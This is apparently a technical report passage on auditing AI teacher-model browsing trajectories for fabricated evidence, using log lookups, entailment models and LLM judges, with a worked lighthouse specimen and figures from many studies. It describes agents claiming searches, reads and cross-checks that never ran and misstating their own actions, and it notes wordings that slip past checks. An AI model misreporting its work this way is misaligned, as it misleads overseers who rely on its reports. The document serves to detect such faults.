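The function `norm` gives equivalent addresses the same form. It puts the host name in lower case, treats "http" and "https" alike, and removes a final slash, anything after "#" and tracking codes. It should leave the rest of the address unchanged, because changing capital letters or removing other parameters can lead to a different page. The harness should record redirects while the teacher browses, since following them months later may lead to another page.

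The condition t < s matters because the student learns each sentence from what came before it. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) also distinguishes a paper's appearance in search results from an attempt to inspect it. It counts an appearance at any point in the run, even if the harness later removes that text from the model's context. To find claims whose evidence was no longer in the teacher's context, a builder has to repeat the lookup on the text that the harness showed the teacher at the step where it made the claim.

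Teachers often cite a page by its title or by a phrase such as "the register", which makes it harder to look up. The agent prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) avoids this by requiring the agent to cite search results by ID. It also allows the agent to open only addresses that a search returned. A checker can then confirm that a cited source exists by looking up its ID. A prompt can't guarantee that the agent will follow these rules, so the harness should also refuse calls that break them. A builder might relax the address rule so that the teacher can follow links from pages it has opened.

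For quotations, the program standardizes spacing and punctuation style, then looks for an exact match. If there is none, it reports how the quotation differs from the closest passage, but it should not accept a quotation just because it is close. In the specimen, twelve of the thirteen words in S3 match page B, a similarity of 92%. A program that accepted anything above 90% would miss the change from "delay" to "storms".

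Numbers need more preparation before they can be checked. Gurram's validator for agents with simulated tools converts dates to one format and times to a 24-hour clock. It also accepts unit conversions and simple results such as the average of a returned list. Gurram changed 20 such choices one at a time. Dropping the time conversion had the largest effect, lowering the agents' measured accuracy from 46.8% to 44.1%.

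Gurram also built a cruder monitor, which worked badly. It withheld any answer containing a number that appeared in no tool output. With GPT-4o-mini, it withheld 62 answers, but the model had failed only 24% of those tasks in a run without the monitor, compared with 56% of all tasks. These percentages are rough because the scoring relied on a crude word match. One reason for the false alarms was that the monitor treated list numbering and parts of dates as factual claims, which other monitors can avoid.

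Claimed actions are the hardest to check against the log. "I searched for" requires a search call, and "I read" requires a successful page read, but "I verified" doesn't correspond to a particular tool. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) gives a checklist for such claims: find the tool call that would support the claim, confirm that it returned relevant data, check that the data support the claim, and count the sources the agent accessed, since one source does not count as cross-referencing. A program can find the call and count the sources, but deciding whether the data are relevant takes judgement. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* sends claims that need such judgement to a separate model, which sees only the claim and the cited material.

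### Results on the specimen

| | What the program looks up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Page C | In the step 3 search results but never opened. Passes as "snippet only" |
| S2 | The address of the notice | Not in the log. Flagged |
| S3 | The quotation from page B | No exact match. The closest passage has "delay" where the teacher wrote "storms". Flagged |
| S4 | Two sources other than page B that give the date | None. Flagged |
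| S5 | 1858 | In no tool output. Flagged |
| S6 | 31 metres on page A | Missing from page A but present on page B. Flagged as misattribution |
| S7 | Thirteen | In no tool output. Flagged wrongly |

The program finds all five faults and raises one false alarm. Accepting any number that equals the difference between two numbers in the log would prevent the false alarm, but it would also let through many invented numbers. A log with 200 different numbers contains 19,900 pairs, so nearly every small whole number would equal the difference between some pair by chance. A safer rule is to allow subtraction only between dates that the teacher names in the same passage, and to send other cases to a judge.

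The faults in the specimen are easy to find because each includes an address, quotation marks, a number or a check that can be counted. Small changes in wording would hide most of them. "Page B blames two winters of storms for the delay" repeats the error in S3 but has no quotation to match. "Renwick was born in Scotland" has no number, and a program that also looked up names would catch it only if no tool output mentioned Scotland for another reason. "The date is well established" implies, but doesn't state, that the teacher checked several sources.

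A match can also be accidental. The program would pass S5 if a page about harbour tolls contained the number 1858, so a pass means only that the program found no fault.

### Looking up an address or fetching it again

Auditors who have only a finished report often re-fetch its citations, opening each address to see whether a page loads. When the complete log is available, re-fetching is a poor substitute for looking up the address there, because whether a page loads now does not show whether the teacher read it. For example, if the notice in S2 happened to exist, re-fetching would pass the citation even though its address is not in the log.

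A dead address does not prove fabrication either. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* looked for failed addresses in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. For OpenAI's deep-research agent, 65% of the failed addresses had an archived copy, so those pages had once existed. For four other OpenAI models, none did, though each model had cited only 300 to 400 addresses in total. The archive is incomplete, so a missing copy does not prove that a model invented the address.

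Many sites also turn away automated visitors. In one of that paper's experiments, 6.6% to 17.0% of addresses, depending on the model, returned error 403 ("forbidden"), and most of these belonged to academic publishers. Of 383 such addresses tried in a full browser, 99.7% led to a working page or to a site that was running but blocked access. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) lists further causes of failure, including timeouts, limits on the number of requests, and software that mistakes a journal reference for a web address.

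| | Page loads today | Page does not load today |
|---|---|---|
| **Address in the log before the claim** | The teacher saw the address. Check the claim against the stored text, since the page may have changed | The teacher saw the address. Check the claim against the stored text |
| **Address not in the log** | Fabricated evidence, though the page is real | Fabricated evidence, whether or not the page ever existed |

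The log determines the label in every row. Re-fetching a cited page is still useful when the log is missing, or when a builder wants to know whether the teacher recalled a real address or made one up.

In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) measured both approaches in a system called NabaOS. Each time the NabaOS harness runs a tool, it writes a receipt with the tool's name, the number of results, a few key facts and hashes of the input and output. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and any change to the text changes the code. The harness signs each receipt with a key that the model never sees, so the model can't forge a receipt.

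The model must then tag each claim as a tool output, an inference, an outside source or an absence ("no emails found"), and name the receipt behind it. A checking program compares counts and facts with the receipt, looks for the premises of an inference, and confirms that a search reported as empty returned nothing. If an agent runs its own tools outside the harness, there are no receipts, so NabaOS re-fetches the cited URLs instead.

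Basu tested the system on 1,800 constructed scenarios in four languages. Of these, 600 were clean, and Basu had inserted an error into each of the other 1,200.

| Inserted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Reference to a tool call that never ran | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact from a tool output | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as a tool output | 82.3% |
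| Cited address that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

The system also raised false alarms on 4% of the clean scenarios. Basu blames the low figure for cited addresses on rate limits, regional blocking and pages that had changed. That explanation fits the case for keeping a log, but the 94.2% and 78.4% figures are for different errors, so they aren't a direct comparison of the two methods.

Natural errors are probably harder to catch than the ones Basu inserted. Each of Basu's fabricated calls cited an ID that did not exist. A program should find every such ID, and Basu does not explain why 5.8% were missed. But a teacher model that writes "I cross-checked this" gives no ID to look up. The check also relies on tags, which saved trajectories lack unless the builder asked the teacher for them during collection. In Basu's experiments, 85% to 92% of responses included the requested tags, depending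 on the model.

### Replaying the tool calls

Gurram's tools were simulated, so the validator can also compute what each tool should have returned. It checks that the agent made every required call in an acceptable order and that the harness ran those calls with the right arguments. It also checks that any bookings or deletions match the request and that the values in the answer come from the right outputs. Each record that fails gets a code for the reason. The code "fabricated" applies when the agent reports values although no call ran, or claims a change that never succeeded.

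Outputs about the wrong city or patient do not count as support. The web equivalent would be a page about a different person named Tobias Renwick, and a simple lookup would not catch the mismatch.

To test the log, Gurram reran every stored successful call whose result depended only on its arguments. All 10,396 outputs matched, apart from the dates on which forecasts were made. Gurram then compared the validator's verdicts with the majority verdicts of three annotators on 85 records. The verdicts differed on 18 records. A review of these against the replayed outputs found the validator right on 16 and the annotators right on none. The other two were unclear. In one, the agent had called an event "All Hands Meeting" instead of "All Hands".

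In eight of the 18 disputed records, the agent described a plausible result without running any tool. The annotators agreed closely with one another, but they had seen only a description of each task, so they were unlikely to notice the missing calls. People who label teacher records need to see the log too. The 16-to-0 result probably makes the validator look somewhat better than it is, because a single person did the review and Gurram developed the rules while looking at parts of the same data.

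The benchmark's answer key, a stored list of correct calls, contradicted the question in 360 of 945 tasks, so the validator derives the required calls from the question instead.

A builder can replay searches over a fixed collection of documents, such as the one in BrowseComp-Plus, as long as the search program stays the same. Live web results and pages change, so the stored output is the only evidence of what the teacher received from them. If the harness saves only the first few lines of each page, claims based on the rest of the page will look unsupported.

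### Tying each claim to a passage

A citation to a page does not show which sentence on the page supports the claim. The link between claim and evidence can also be lost later, when a dataset builder downloads a page again, shortens a long output or merges files from several runs. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built EC-Agent, a system that stores this link explicitly.

For each claim, EC-Agent records the claim's position in the agent's output, the source document, and the position, exact text and hash of the supporting passage. For the date in the specimen, the record would give page B, characters 33 to 73 counting from zero, and the text "showed its first light on 3 October 1907". Another hash covers the sequence of events up to the answer, and a final hash combines all these parts with the version of the source. If someone attaches the passage to another claim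 or replaces the page with a newer copy, the final hash no longer matches.

The system detected 1,275 of the 1,280 such substitutions the researchers made, and it rejected 0.3% of valid records. When the researchers moved evidence from one claim to another, EC-Agent detected 99% of the swaps, compared with 18% for a simpler system that kept citations and a log separately.

An intact link does not show that the passage supports the claim. In another test, EC-Agent rejected all 144 records with damage such as an altered quotation or reordered events, but it accepted all 16 claims written to fool its basic word-matching rule. That rule passes a claim if at least half of its words appear in the passage. Without its quotation marks, S3 would pass too, because 11 of its 12 distinct words appear on page B (the rule ignores single characters such as "3"). Hu and colleagues therefore report separately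 whether a record is intact and whether the evidence supports the claim.

The guarantee also assumes that the harness recorded what actually happened. People building a training set usually run the harness themselves and have little reason to expect forgery, since the teacher can't write to the log. For them, the signatures are probably less useful than the stored text and character positions, which let a reviewer go straight to the passage and detect accidental damage to the data.

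### Comparing the teacher's account with an independent log

Some systems have the agent write its own structured record of each step, including the tools it used, but that record can be wrong. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reported a search in the Montreal region when its request had specified Ashburn.

Vispute and Kadam's design places recording programs between the agent and its tools. These programs save every request, response, command and file change in a folder that the agent can't alter. After the run, a program called a reconciler compares the agent's own account with this independent log. A call that appears only in the agent's account may be fabricated, and a call that appears only in the log is one the agent left out. The reconciler also compares tool names and arguments, then gives the run a score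 between 0 and 1. They describe a planned evaluation but report no detection rates.

A builder should treat actions missing from a report differently from claims the log doesn't support, because agents normally leave out most of what they do. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with the tool logs from a collection of 5,851 real sessions, and found that the reports referred to about one action in eleven. A score that penalised omissions would therefore mark down nearly every teacher record, including those with no false statements. The check should instead flag claimed calls that are missing from the log and claimed arguments that differ from the logged ones. If a teacher's report describes a search for the harbour board's notice, but the logged query was "Tobias Renwick lighthouse", the description is false even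 though a search did run.

"Not in log" is strong evidence only if the log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* includes a case in which an agent's signed log lists three emails while the mail gateway shows four. A signature can show that the three entries are genuine, but not that the log is complete. For web research, the harness can number its calls, and a builder can compare the total with the search provider's usage record. If calls are missing, any claim that they might have supported is undecidable.

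Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 71 works in *From Agent Traces to Trust* and found little reporting of logs that reveal tampering. None of the benchmarks they catalogued tests the whole chain of records from an agent's actions to the evidence for its claims.

### Finding claims of checking in ordinary prose

Before a program can look up a claimed action, it has to recognise that a sentence claims one. Maxwell tested how well a list of phrases, combined with signed receipts, detects false claims of completed actions, such as saving a file. On a fixed set of 250 examples, the phrase list caught 30% of the false claims. On 60 new runs in which models wrote about real tool calls, some of which Maxwell had made fail, it caught none of the 26 false claims.

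Maxwell's full system uses a small trained classifier to spot action claims. It caught 25 of the 26, but it also flagged 13 of the 34 sound replies. Six of these false alarms came from unfamiliar tool names. The other seven came from honest reports of failure, because the system split sentences like "I attempted the update, but it failed" at the comma and treated the first half as a claim of success. Maxwell accepts such errors because a false alarm causes only one retry. In a training set, it may remove a good record, so a builder should send flagged sentences for review before deleting anything.

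Research teachers describe their work differently from agents that save files, so neither detection rate predicts the rate for browsing records. But the drop from 30% to zero is a good reason to test a phrase list on the teacher's own writing. A builder could have people mark every claim of searching, reading or checking in a sample of records, then count how many the program recognises.

A program that recognises every claim will still leave many undecided. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched claims to log entries by file name or command where they could, which settled 45.2% of the verdicts. A language model decided another 52.8%. In a sample of 99 of its verdicts, it accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a human coder had judged unsupported.

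Builders who have not yet collected their records can reduce vague claims by prompting the teacher to include a call number with each claim that it checked something, as in "confirmed by call 4". The number may still be wrong, but a program can look up call 4 and check whether it ran and what it returned.

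## Judging whether the retrieved text supports a claim

A lookup can establish that "1907" appears on page B, but not that the sentence around it is about the first lighting of the tower. A person or a language model has to read the retrieved text and decide whether the claim follows from it.

### Why finding the answer in the text is not enough

Finding the reference answer somewhere in a trajectory's tool outputs is weak evidence that the trajectory is well supported. Selvam and Ghosh (2026) collected data that show this in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*. They ran the same GPT-5.4 agent on 100 hard questions with three commercial search services, Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl. A program searched the titles, snippets and opened pages for the reference answer. Separately, a judge model read each retrieved document and decided whether it made the question answerable, which is a stricter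 test than whether it mentions the answer.

| | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, out of 100 questions | 75 | 75 | 74 |
| Wrong answers although the reference answer appears in the retrieved text | 57 | 56 | 53 |
| Questions, answered rightly or wrongly, with a supporting document | 33 | 24 | 19 |

Only 33 questions had a supporting document under Brave, so for at least 24 of the 57 wrong answers, the text contained the right words but no document supported the correct answer. The minimum is 32 for Tavily and 34 for Firecrawl. The judge considered one document at a time, so it may have missed cases where two pages together supported the answer. One of the researchers checked a sample of its decisions on whether a document supported the answer and agreed with 55 of the 58 clear ones.

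In one example, the correct answer was five, the number of winning seasons Blake Shelton had between 2015 and 2023. One snippet listed those seasons, but others gave a lifetime total of nine, and the agent answered nine. Searching the retrieved text for either number would have found a match, so a match alone doesn't show that the text supports the answer. Keeping only records with correct answers would remove this one, but when a teacher model guesses correctly, its answer can also appear in its log in text that doesn't support it.

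### Splitting the text into claims

The retrieved text can support only part of a long sentence, so a judge needs shorter pieces. Zhan and colleagues use a language model to split an agent's text into claims and then refine them. Each claim must state one checkable fact, keep any conditions that limit it, and make sense on its own. For example, "Renwick designed the bridge, and his tower showed its first light in 1907" becomes one claim about Tobias Renwick and the Corvane swing bridge, and another about the tower at Skerrow Point. If the model fills in the wrong name, the judge will assess a claim that the teacher never made, so a builder should save the position of the original sentence with each claim.

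The splitting instructions also exclude speculation, opinions, web addresses and vague summaries of progress. Excluding speculation suits a training set, since a guess during a search is not a fault. The other exclusions are riskier, because the model could drop S4, "I cross-checked this in two other sources", as a vague summary, and S2 because it contains little besides an address. To avoid losing them, a builder can extract addresses and statements about the teacher's own actions before splitting, and check those against the log.

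### Choosing the evidence

Zhan and colleagues check each claim in the final report against only the pages that the agent cited for it, and check claims made along the way against everything the agent retrieved. Checking training data also requires the time limit from the lookup stage, so that a claim at step 3 is compared only with outputs that the teacher had received before writing it.

Judging a claim against whole pages takes a lot of computation, and much of the text is irrelevant. Zhan and colleagues cut each page into passages of 15 sentences. An embedding model converts the claim and each passage into lists of numbers, which are close together when the texts have similar meanings. The program drops passages whose similarity to the claim is below 0.4, another model ranks the rest, and the five highest-ranked passages become the evidence.

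If this search misses the supporting passage, a sound claim looks unsupported. On FEVER, a set of short claims to check against Wikipedia, raising the similarity threshold from 0.4 to 0.7 lowered the whole procedure's accuracy from 95.2% to 80.3%. Zhan and colleagues could not measure how often the search misses evidence in real research trajectories, because nobody has marked the right passages in them. A sensible precaution is to repeat the search with more passages, or the full cited page, before accepting an "unsupported" verdict.

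The selected passages first go to an entailment model, a small model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. If it is more than 99% confident that a passage supports the claim, the claim passes. Otherwise, a larger language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judges the claim. In a test on part of FEVER, the entailment model passed 261 of 659 claims, and 98.5% of those decisions were correct. On part of SciFact-Open, a collection of scientific claims and research abstracts, it passed 111 of 279, and 90.1% were correct. The other 11 or so scientific claims were unsupported but passed without DeepSeek-V3.2 checking them.

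Using both models gave only about five more correct answers on FEVER and one more on SciFact-Open than sending everything to the judge. The main benefit is that it reduces the judge's workload by about 40%.

### Separating fabrication from misattribution

Zhan and colleagues compare every claim with its evidence in a first round. They save the supported claims, along with the passages that support them. Claims that fail go to a second round:

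1. If the claim has a citation, the program searches all the retrieved pages. Support on another page makes the claim a misattribution. If no page supports it, the claim counts as a fabrication.
2. If the claim is from an intermediate step, the judge compares it with up to ten similar claims that have already passed. The claim also passes if it follows from them or is a reasonable reflection on them. Otherwise it counts as a fabrication.

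The overall score is the share of claims that end up in either group:

$$H_G = \frac{|C_{\text{fabrication}}| + |C_{\text{misattribution}}|}{|C_{\text{total}}|}$$

"Fabrication" here includes claims that are merely unsupported, so a builder who wants to count invented pages and invented checks separately has to use the lookup results. The score also depends on how finely the model splits the text. A sentence with one false detail counts as one bad claim out of one if the model keeps it whole, but one out of four if the model splits it into four claims.

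The procedure reached 95.2% accuracy on FEVER and 87.3% on SciFact-Open. For both benchmarks, Zhan and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence contradicted it or was insufficient. The benchmarks test the search for passages as well as the verdict, but their claims are short and self-contained, and none describes what an agent did, so accuracy could be lower on a teacher's reasoning.

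Zhan and colleagues also had two people annotate 20 research trajectories, about 8,800 pieces in total. Before discussing their differences, the annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then improved their instructions over three rounds, and the share of pieces with a discrepancy fell from 71% to 46% and then to about 4%. The annotators checked how the program had parsed and split the text, assessed the agent's plans, and traced errors from one step to another. They did not check its verdicts on whether pages supported claims, so the kappa score does not measure how often those verdicts are right.

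Zhan and colleagues told the judge to choose "supported" in ambiguous cases, and the comparison with earlier claims also allows common knowledge. These lenient instructions make a measured fault rate more likely to be too low than too high. Someone removing faults from a training set may prefer the wording in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, which requires the judge to find full support in the cited material alone, without adding assumptions.

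### The statements that lookup left open

In the lighthouse specimen, lookup settled the invented address in S2, the altered quotation in S3 and the wrong page in S6. It found the page cited in S1 but did not compare the page's content with the claim. It flagged S4, S5 and S7, which each need some interpretation. The table shows how the procedure would treat S1, S4, S5, S7 and a version of S3 without quotation marks.

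| Statement | Evidence | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| S1: the family papers include letters about the lens | Title and snippet of page C | Supported |
| S3, reworded: storms delayed the lighting for two winters | Page B, which mentions delay but no storms | Fabrication, unless a lenient judge passes it |
| S4: "I cross-checked this in two other sources" | No page describes what the teacher did | Uncertain |
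| S5: Renwick was born in 1858 | No passage gives a birth year | Fabrication in Zhan and colleagues' broad sense |
| S7: the light came thirteen years after the bridge | 1894 on page A and 1907 on page B | Depends on the teacher's earlier claims |

S7 fails the first round because the procedure looks for one passage that supports the whole claim, and no passage contains both dates. It can pass the second round if the teacher has already stated the two dates and both statements have passed. Otherwise, the judge needs to read the relevant passages from both pages together. The judge's instructions should allow simple arithmetic on dates in the evidence.

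In the second round, the judge also receives relevant actions, which the program extracts from the agent's stated plans. If the teacher had written "Next, check the date in other sources" and then done nothing, the judge could still pass S4 because of that plan. A better input is the list of calls that ran and the pages they returned.

For S5, the judge may rely on its own memory. If Renwick were a real engineer, the judge might know the birth year and accept the claim without finding it in the evidence. The instruction to use only the supplied text should reduce this problem, but a builder can test for it by pairing some true, well-known claims with irrelevant passages and checking whether the judge accepts them, which would show that it is using its own knowledge.

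### How closely judges agree with people

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, a paper from T-Tech, compared a GPT-5.5 judge with human reviewers on 1,025 answers from customer-support agents. The judge flagged whole answers that contained unsupported statements, distorted the evidence or broke the rules for replies. At least three people reviewed each answer, and an answer counted as faulty if any of them found an error.

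The judge had a precision of 0.83, meaning that 83% of the answers it flagged were faulty according to the reviewers. Its recall was 0.74, so it caught 74% of the faulty answers. Kappa was only 0.378. Together with the 291 disagreements, these figures imply approximately the following counts:

| | Reviewers found an error | Reviewers found none |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged the answer | 523 | 107 |
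| Judge passed the answer | 184 | 211 |

Precision measured on one set of answers can't be assumed to hold on another, because it depends on the share of answers that are faulty. The reviewers found errors in 69% of these answers, so a judge that flagged every answer would have had a precision of 0.69. The actual judge flagged about a third of the answers in which reviewers found no errors. If it kept the same recall and false-alarm rate on data where only 10% of answers were faulty, about one in five of its flags would be correct.

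However, the reviewers were not assessing whether the agent's evidence supported its answers. They rated the quality of the advice, and they could consult live customer records that the agent and the judge didn't have. T-Tech examined all 291 disagreements and found several causes:

| Cause of the disagreement | Answers |
|---|---|
| The judge caught a missing piece of required information that reviewers had overlooked | 40 |
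| The judge flagged an unsupported addition that reviewers considered harmless | 67 |
| Reviewers flagged currency symbols that the annotation software had corrupted | 70 |
| The judge missed a substantive error | 103 |
| Other | 11 |

Correcting the reviewers' labels for the overlooked omissions and the corrupted symbols raised kappa to 0.619. The 67 unsupported additions still counted as disagreements, although a judge checking for evidence was right to flag them. But labels were corrected only where the judge and reviewers disagreed, so the corrections could only increase agreement. T-Tech did not report reviewing the roughly 211 answers that both had passed, which could contain shared mistakes.

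Human reviewers of a set of browsing records should see the same tool outputs as the judge, in the same form, and answer the same question. Otherwise, low agreement could mean that the judge is poor, that the reviewers had different evidence, or that the software damaged the text. A small sample with matching evidence would be more useful than a large one without it.

T-Tech also tested a model that checked individual claims in human operators' replies. On 100 examples, it caught 90% of the claims that lacked full support, but a third of the claims it flagged were in fact fully supported. The developers had tuned it to miss few such claims, even if that meant more false alarms. The judge in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study of coding agents erred the other way, accepting more than half of the claims that a human coder had rejected. Whether a judge accepts or rejects too many claims depends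 on its instructions and its task, so a builder has to measure it.

The choice of judge also has a large effect. T-Tech gave four judges the same instructions and evidence to assess answers from two support models, called A and B here.

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged, model A | 13.6% | 14.5% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Answers flagged, model B | 8.6% | 9.5% | 1.7% | 1.5% |

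All four judges flagged fewer of model B's answers than of model A's, and each difference was statistically significant. But the share of model A's answers they flagged ranged from 4.5% to 14.5%. A single judge may therefore be good enough to choose between two teachers, provided it assesses both. Its flag rate is a poor estimate of how many faults a training set contains, and published rates from different judges are not comparable.

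### Testing a judge on pairs of records

Another way to test a judge is to create faults deliberately, which avoids having to rely on human labels. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* did this with records from a personal-assistant agent. Its researchers made 637 pairs, each with a faulty version and a clean version of the same record, and gave the judge one criterion to assess for each pair. Four of the 13 types of fault are especially relevant to claims about evidence:

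| Change to the faulty version | Clean version | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a successful call and its output | Keep both | The call occurred successfully |
| Move a call and its output after the final reply | Keep the original order | The call came before the reply |
| Replace a successful output with an error | Keep the successful output | The call completed without an error |
| Add a claim about an action the agent never took | Add a claim about an action it did take | The agent performed the claimed action |

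The paper's own system, Sauron, searches the record in small portions and has a separate model call check each interpretive finding against its source. Running on GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected 97% of the faults and flagged 2% of the clean versions. These rates combine all 13 fault types, so they don't measure how well Sauron detects any single type in the table.

Other judging systems used the same model but did much worse. Autorubric, which normally reads only the user's request and the final reply, detected 51% of faults and wrongly flagged 68% of clean versions. With the full execution record, it detected 84% and wrongly flagged 13%. Gandalf, another system, detected 52% of faults and wrongly flagged 43% of clean versions without the record, compared with 74% and 7% with it. Access to the record clearly helps, but a judge can still overlook things in it.

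The researchers also tested Sauron with parts removed one at a time, using a smaller set of 860 criteria. The full system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.96. Removing the execution record lowered the score by 0.15. Removing the separate check of interpretive findings lowered it by only 0.03, though that check accounted for about a third of the cost. A builder with limited money should therefore make sure the execution record is complete before paying for a more elaborate judge.

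Natural faults in a teacher's record are probably harder to detect than those in the tests. In the tests on calls, the criteria named the call in question, but with a claim like "I cross-checked this", the judge has to work out which calls would count. The tests also excluded records where an identical successful call could have confused the result.

A builder can make similar pairs from the teacher's own records. If the builder deletes step 4 from the log in the lighthouse specimen but keeps the teacher's date, the claim "Page B gives 3 October 1907" should fail. Moving step 4 after the claim tests whether the judge ignores text retrieved too late, and replacing the page with "access denied" tests whether it detects a failed call. The untouched record should pass each time. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate gives a useful single score, because a judge that flags everything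 gets zero.

### Judging from a shortened record

Judges often receive less than the full log. A harness may have summarised old steps, a helper agent may have done part of the work out of view, or the builder may supply only a few passages to save money. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) tested whether a judge's correct verdicts hold when the record is shortened but the agent's conduct stays the same. They used seven language models and four sets of agent records. The tasks included assessing individual steps, judging safety and choosing the better of two attempts, but not checking claims in web research.

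When the researchers presented several operations as one, judges lost 31.0% of the verdicts they had got right with the original record. Hiding a helper's work had almost the same effect, at 30.9%, and replacing earlier history with a marker cost 20.3%. A lost verdict could be either wrong or missing. Which one it was depended strongly on how the judge worked, as these figures for merged operations show:

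| How the judge worked | Became wrong | No usable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| Identified the evidence before answering | 10.6% | 24.0% |
| Identified the evidence, answered, then audited the answer | 9.4% | 39.9% |

The judge that answered directly lost the fewest verdicts overall, but it made more wrong decisions. When building a training set, a missing verdict is easier to handle than a wrong one because the program can retrieve more of the log and try again. The percentages cover only verdicts that each method originally got right, so they don't compare the methods on the same records.

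Restoring the missing material recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts and spoiled 5.2% of those that had survived. In a smaller experiment with two models, Sheshanarayana and Goli compared this with two simpler remedies. Asking again with the same shortened record recovered 23% to 33% of the lost verdicts, which suggests that some losses came from unstable judging rather than missing evidence. Adding the names of the hidden actions, without their arguments or outputs, recovered 34% to 54%. Restoring the exact record recovered 74% to 83%.

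These results favour letting the judge answer "cannot tell" and then giving it the original outputs. If a shortened record contains the statement "date confirmed", the program should label the statement as model-written so that the judge doesn't treat it as a tool output.

### The number of judge calls

The trajectories that Zhan and colleagues' annotators examined contained about 286 claims each. Suppose the entailment model settles 40% of them, as it did on the two benchmarks, and a fifth of all claims need a second round. That is slightly below the 22% to 32% that Zhan and colleagues classed as fabricated or misattributed on tasks chosen to provoke such errors. If one judge call covers all five passages for a claim, the totals are:

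| | One trajectory | 10,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 286 | 2,860,000 |
| Settled by the entailment model | 114 | 1,144,000 |
| Judge calls in the first round | 172 | 1,716,000 |
| Judge calls in the second round | 57 | 572,000 |
| Total judge calls | 229 | 2,288,000 |

Without the entailment model, the first round alone would need 2.86 million calls. At 30 tokens per sentence, five passages of 15 sentences each contain about 2,250 tokens, so the evidence in the table's 2.3 million calls would total roughly five billion tokens. That total excludes splitting the text into claims. Human annotators took 10 to 20 seconds for each piece, and at that speed one pass through 2.86 million claims would take about 8,000 to 16,000 hours.

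A teacher that gives short answers may make fewer claims than the agents in that study, several of which write long reports. Lookup can also settle many claims before they reach the judge. Grouping claims that depend on the same pages saves more. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* reports that removing the grouping of related criteria raised the cost by 63% and slightly lowered F1. Each claim still needs its own verdict, since one supported claim doesn't show that the others in its group are supported.

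With this many claims, even a small false-alarm rate becomes a problem. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of sound claims, and its mistakes are independent. A trajectory with 286 sound claims would receive nearly six false flags on average, and its chance of receiving none would be

$$0.98^{286} \approx 0.003$$

A rule that deletes every flagged trajectory would therefore discard 99.7% of the sound ones. Sending the flagged claims to a second judge, and requiring both to agree, would lower the false-alarm rate to 0.04% if the two judges made unrelated mistakes. About 89% of sound trajectories would then have no confirmed flag. If each judge detects 97% of faults, the two together would confirm about 94%. But language models often misjudge the same passages, so a second judge will remove fewer false alarms than calculated here.

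## Estimating how often correct answers come with unsupported evidence

A builder can use lookup and a judge to measure how many trajectories in a training set reach the right answer but contain unsupported claims. Nobody appears to have published that figure for a released set of teacher trajectories. The closest measurements cover faulty tool calls, research agents' claims, cited addresses and answers about stored conversations. Any of these could greatly overestimate or underestimate the missing figure, because each measures something different.

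### Released training sets

MiroVerse is an open collection of hard research questions with partial trajectories. Li and colleagues used about 6,000 of its questions for *OpenResearcher* but rejected its trajectories, partly because the "retrieved evidence may not support the final answer". They did not report how often this happened. They had a different teacher model, GPT-OSS-120B, attempt the questions from scratch and released more than 97,000 new trajectories. About 55,000 of these ended in a correct answer and were used for training. The other filters removed trajectories that were too long, had malformed tool calls or reached no conclusion, but none checked claims against tool outputs.

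The *OpenResearcher* set should be fairly easy to audit. The teacher searched a fixed collection of about 15 million documents, so an auditor can repeat its searches. Its instructions also required it to cite pages by line number, so a program can check the exact lines cited.

*Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) also released all the data behind its search agents. It audited leakage, which occurs when an agent finds a benchmark's answers online during a test. Five agents from other developers tried to reach such material in 2.1% to 11.2% of their runs. A further experiment, more relevant to training data, tested models without any retrieval. GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of the questions in BrowseComp, while a group of open-weight models averaged 1.5%. A teacher model like GPT-5.5 could therefore answer up to 28% of the questions from memory, though it may still search honestly on all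 of them.

*VGR-Searcher* (2026), a project on search agents that work with images, comes closest to a direct audit. Its developers used a program to check 3,609 teacher trajectories with correct answers for malformed arguments, empty search queries, references to images that the harness had never registered, and inaccessible addresses with no basis in the earlier text. Dropping every flagged trajectory would have removed up to 40.1% of the 3,609.

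The true rate of fabricated evidence could be below or above 40.1%. It could be lower because that figure includes empty queries, which are clumsy but assert nothing, and the paper doesn't report them separately. It could be higher because the program examined only tool calls, so a trajectory with flawless calls could still contain an invented cross-check. When the developers made the teacher retry its faulty calls, its accuracy changed little, which suggests that these faults had little effect on whether the answer was right.

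Some developers already run most of an audit while filtering their data. In *OneSearch-VL* (2026), a recipe for research with images and video, a second judge examines the trajectories that pass the correct-answer filter and rejects those that contradict their tool outputs. *SearchArt* uses a judge to choose among successful trajectories, partly by how well the evidence supports them. The share of correct trajectories that such a judge rejects would be useful, but hard to interpret unless developers recorded the reason for each rejection, because both judges also penalise repetitive or inefficient searching.

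### Correct answers without the expected pages

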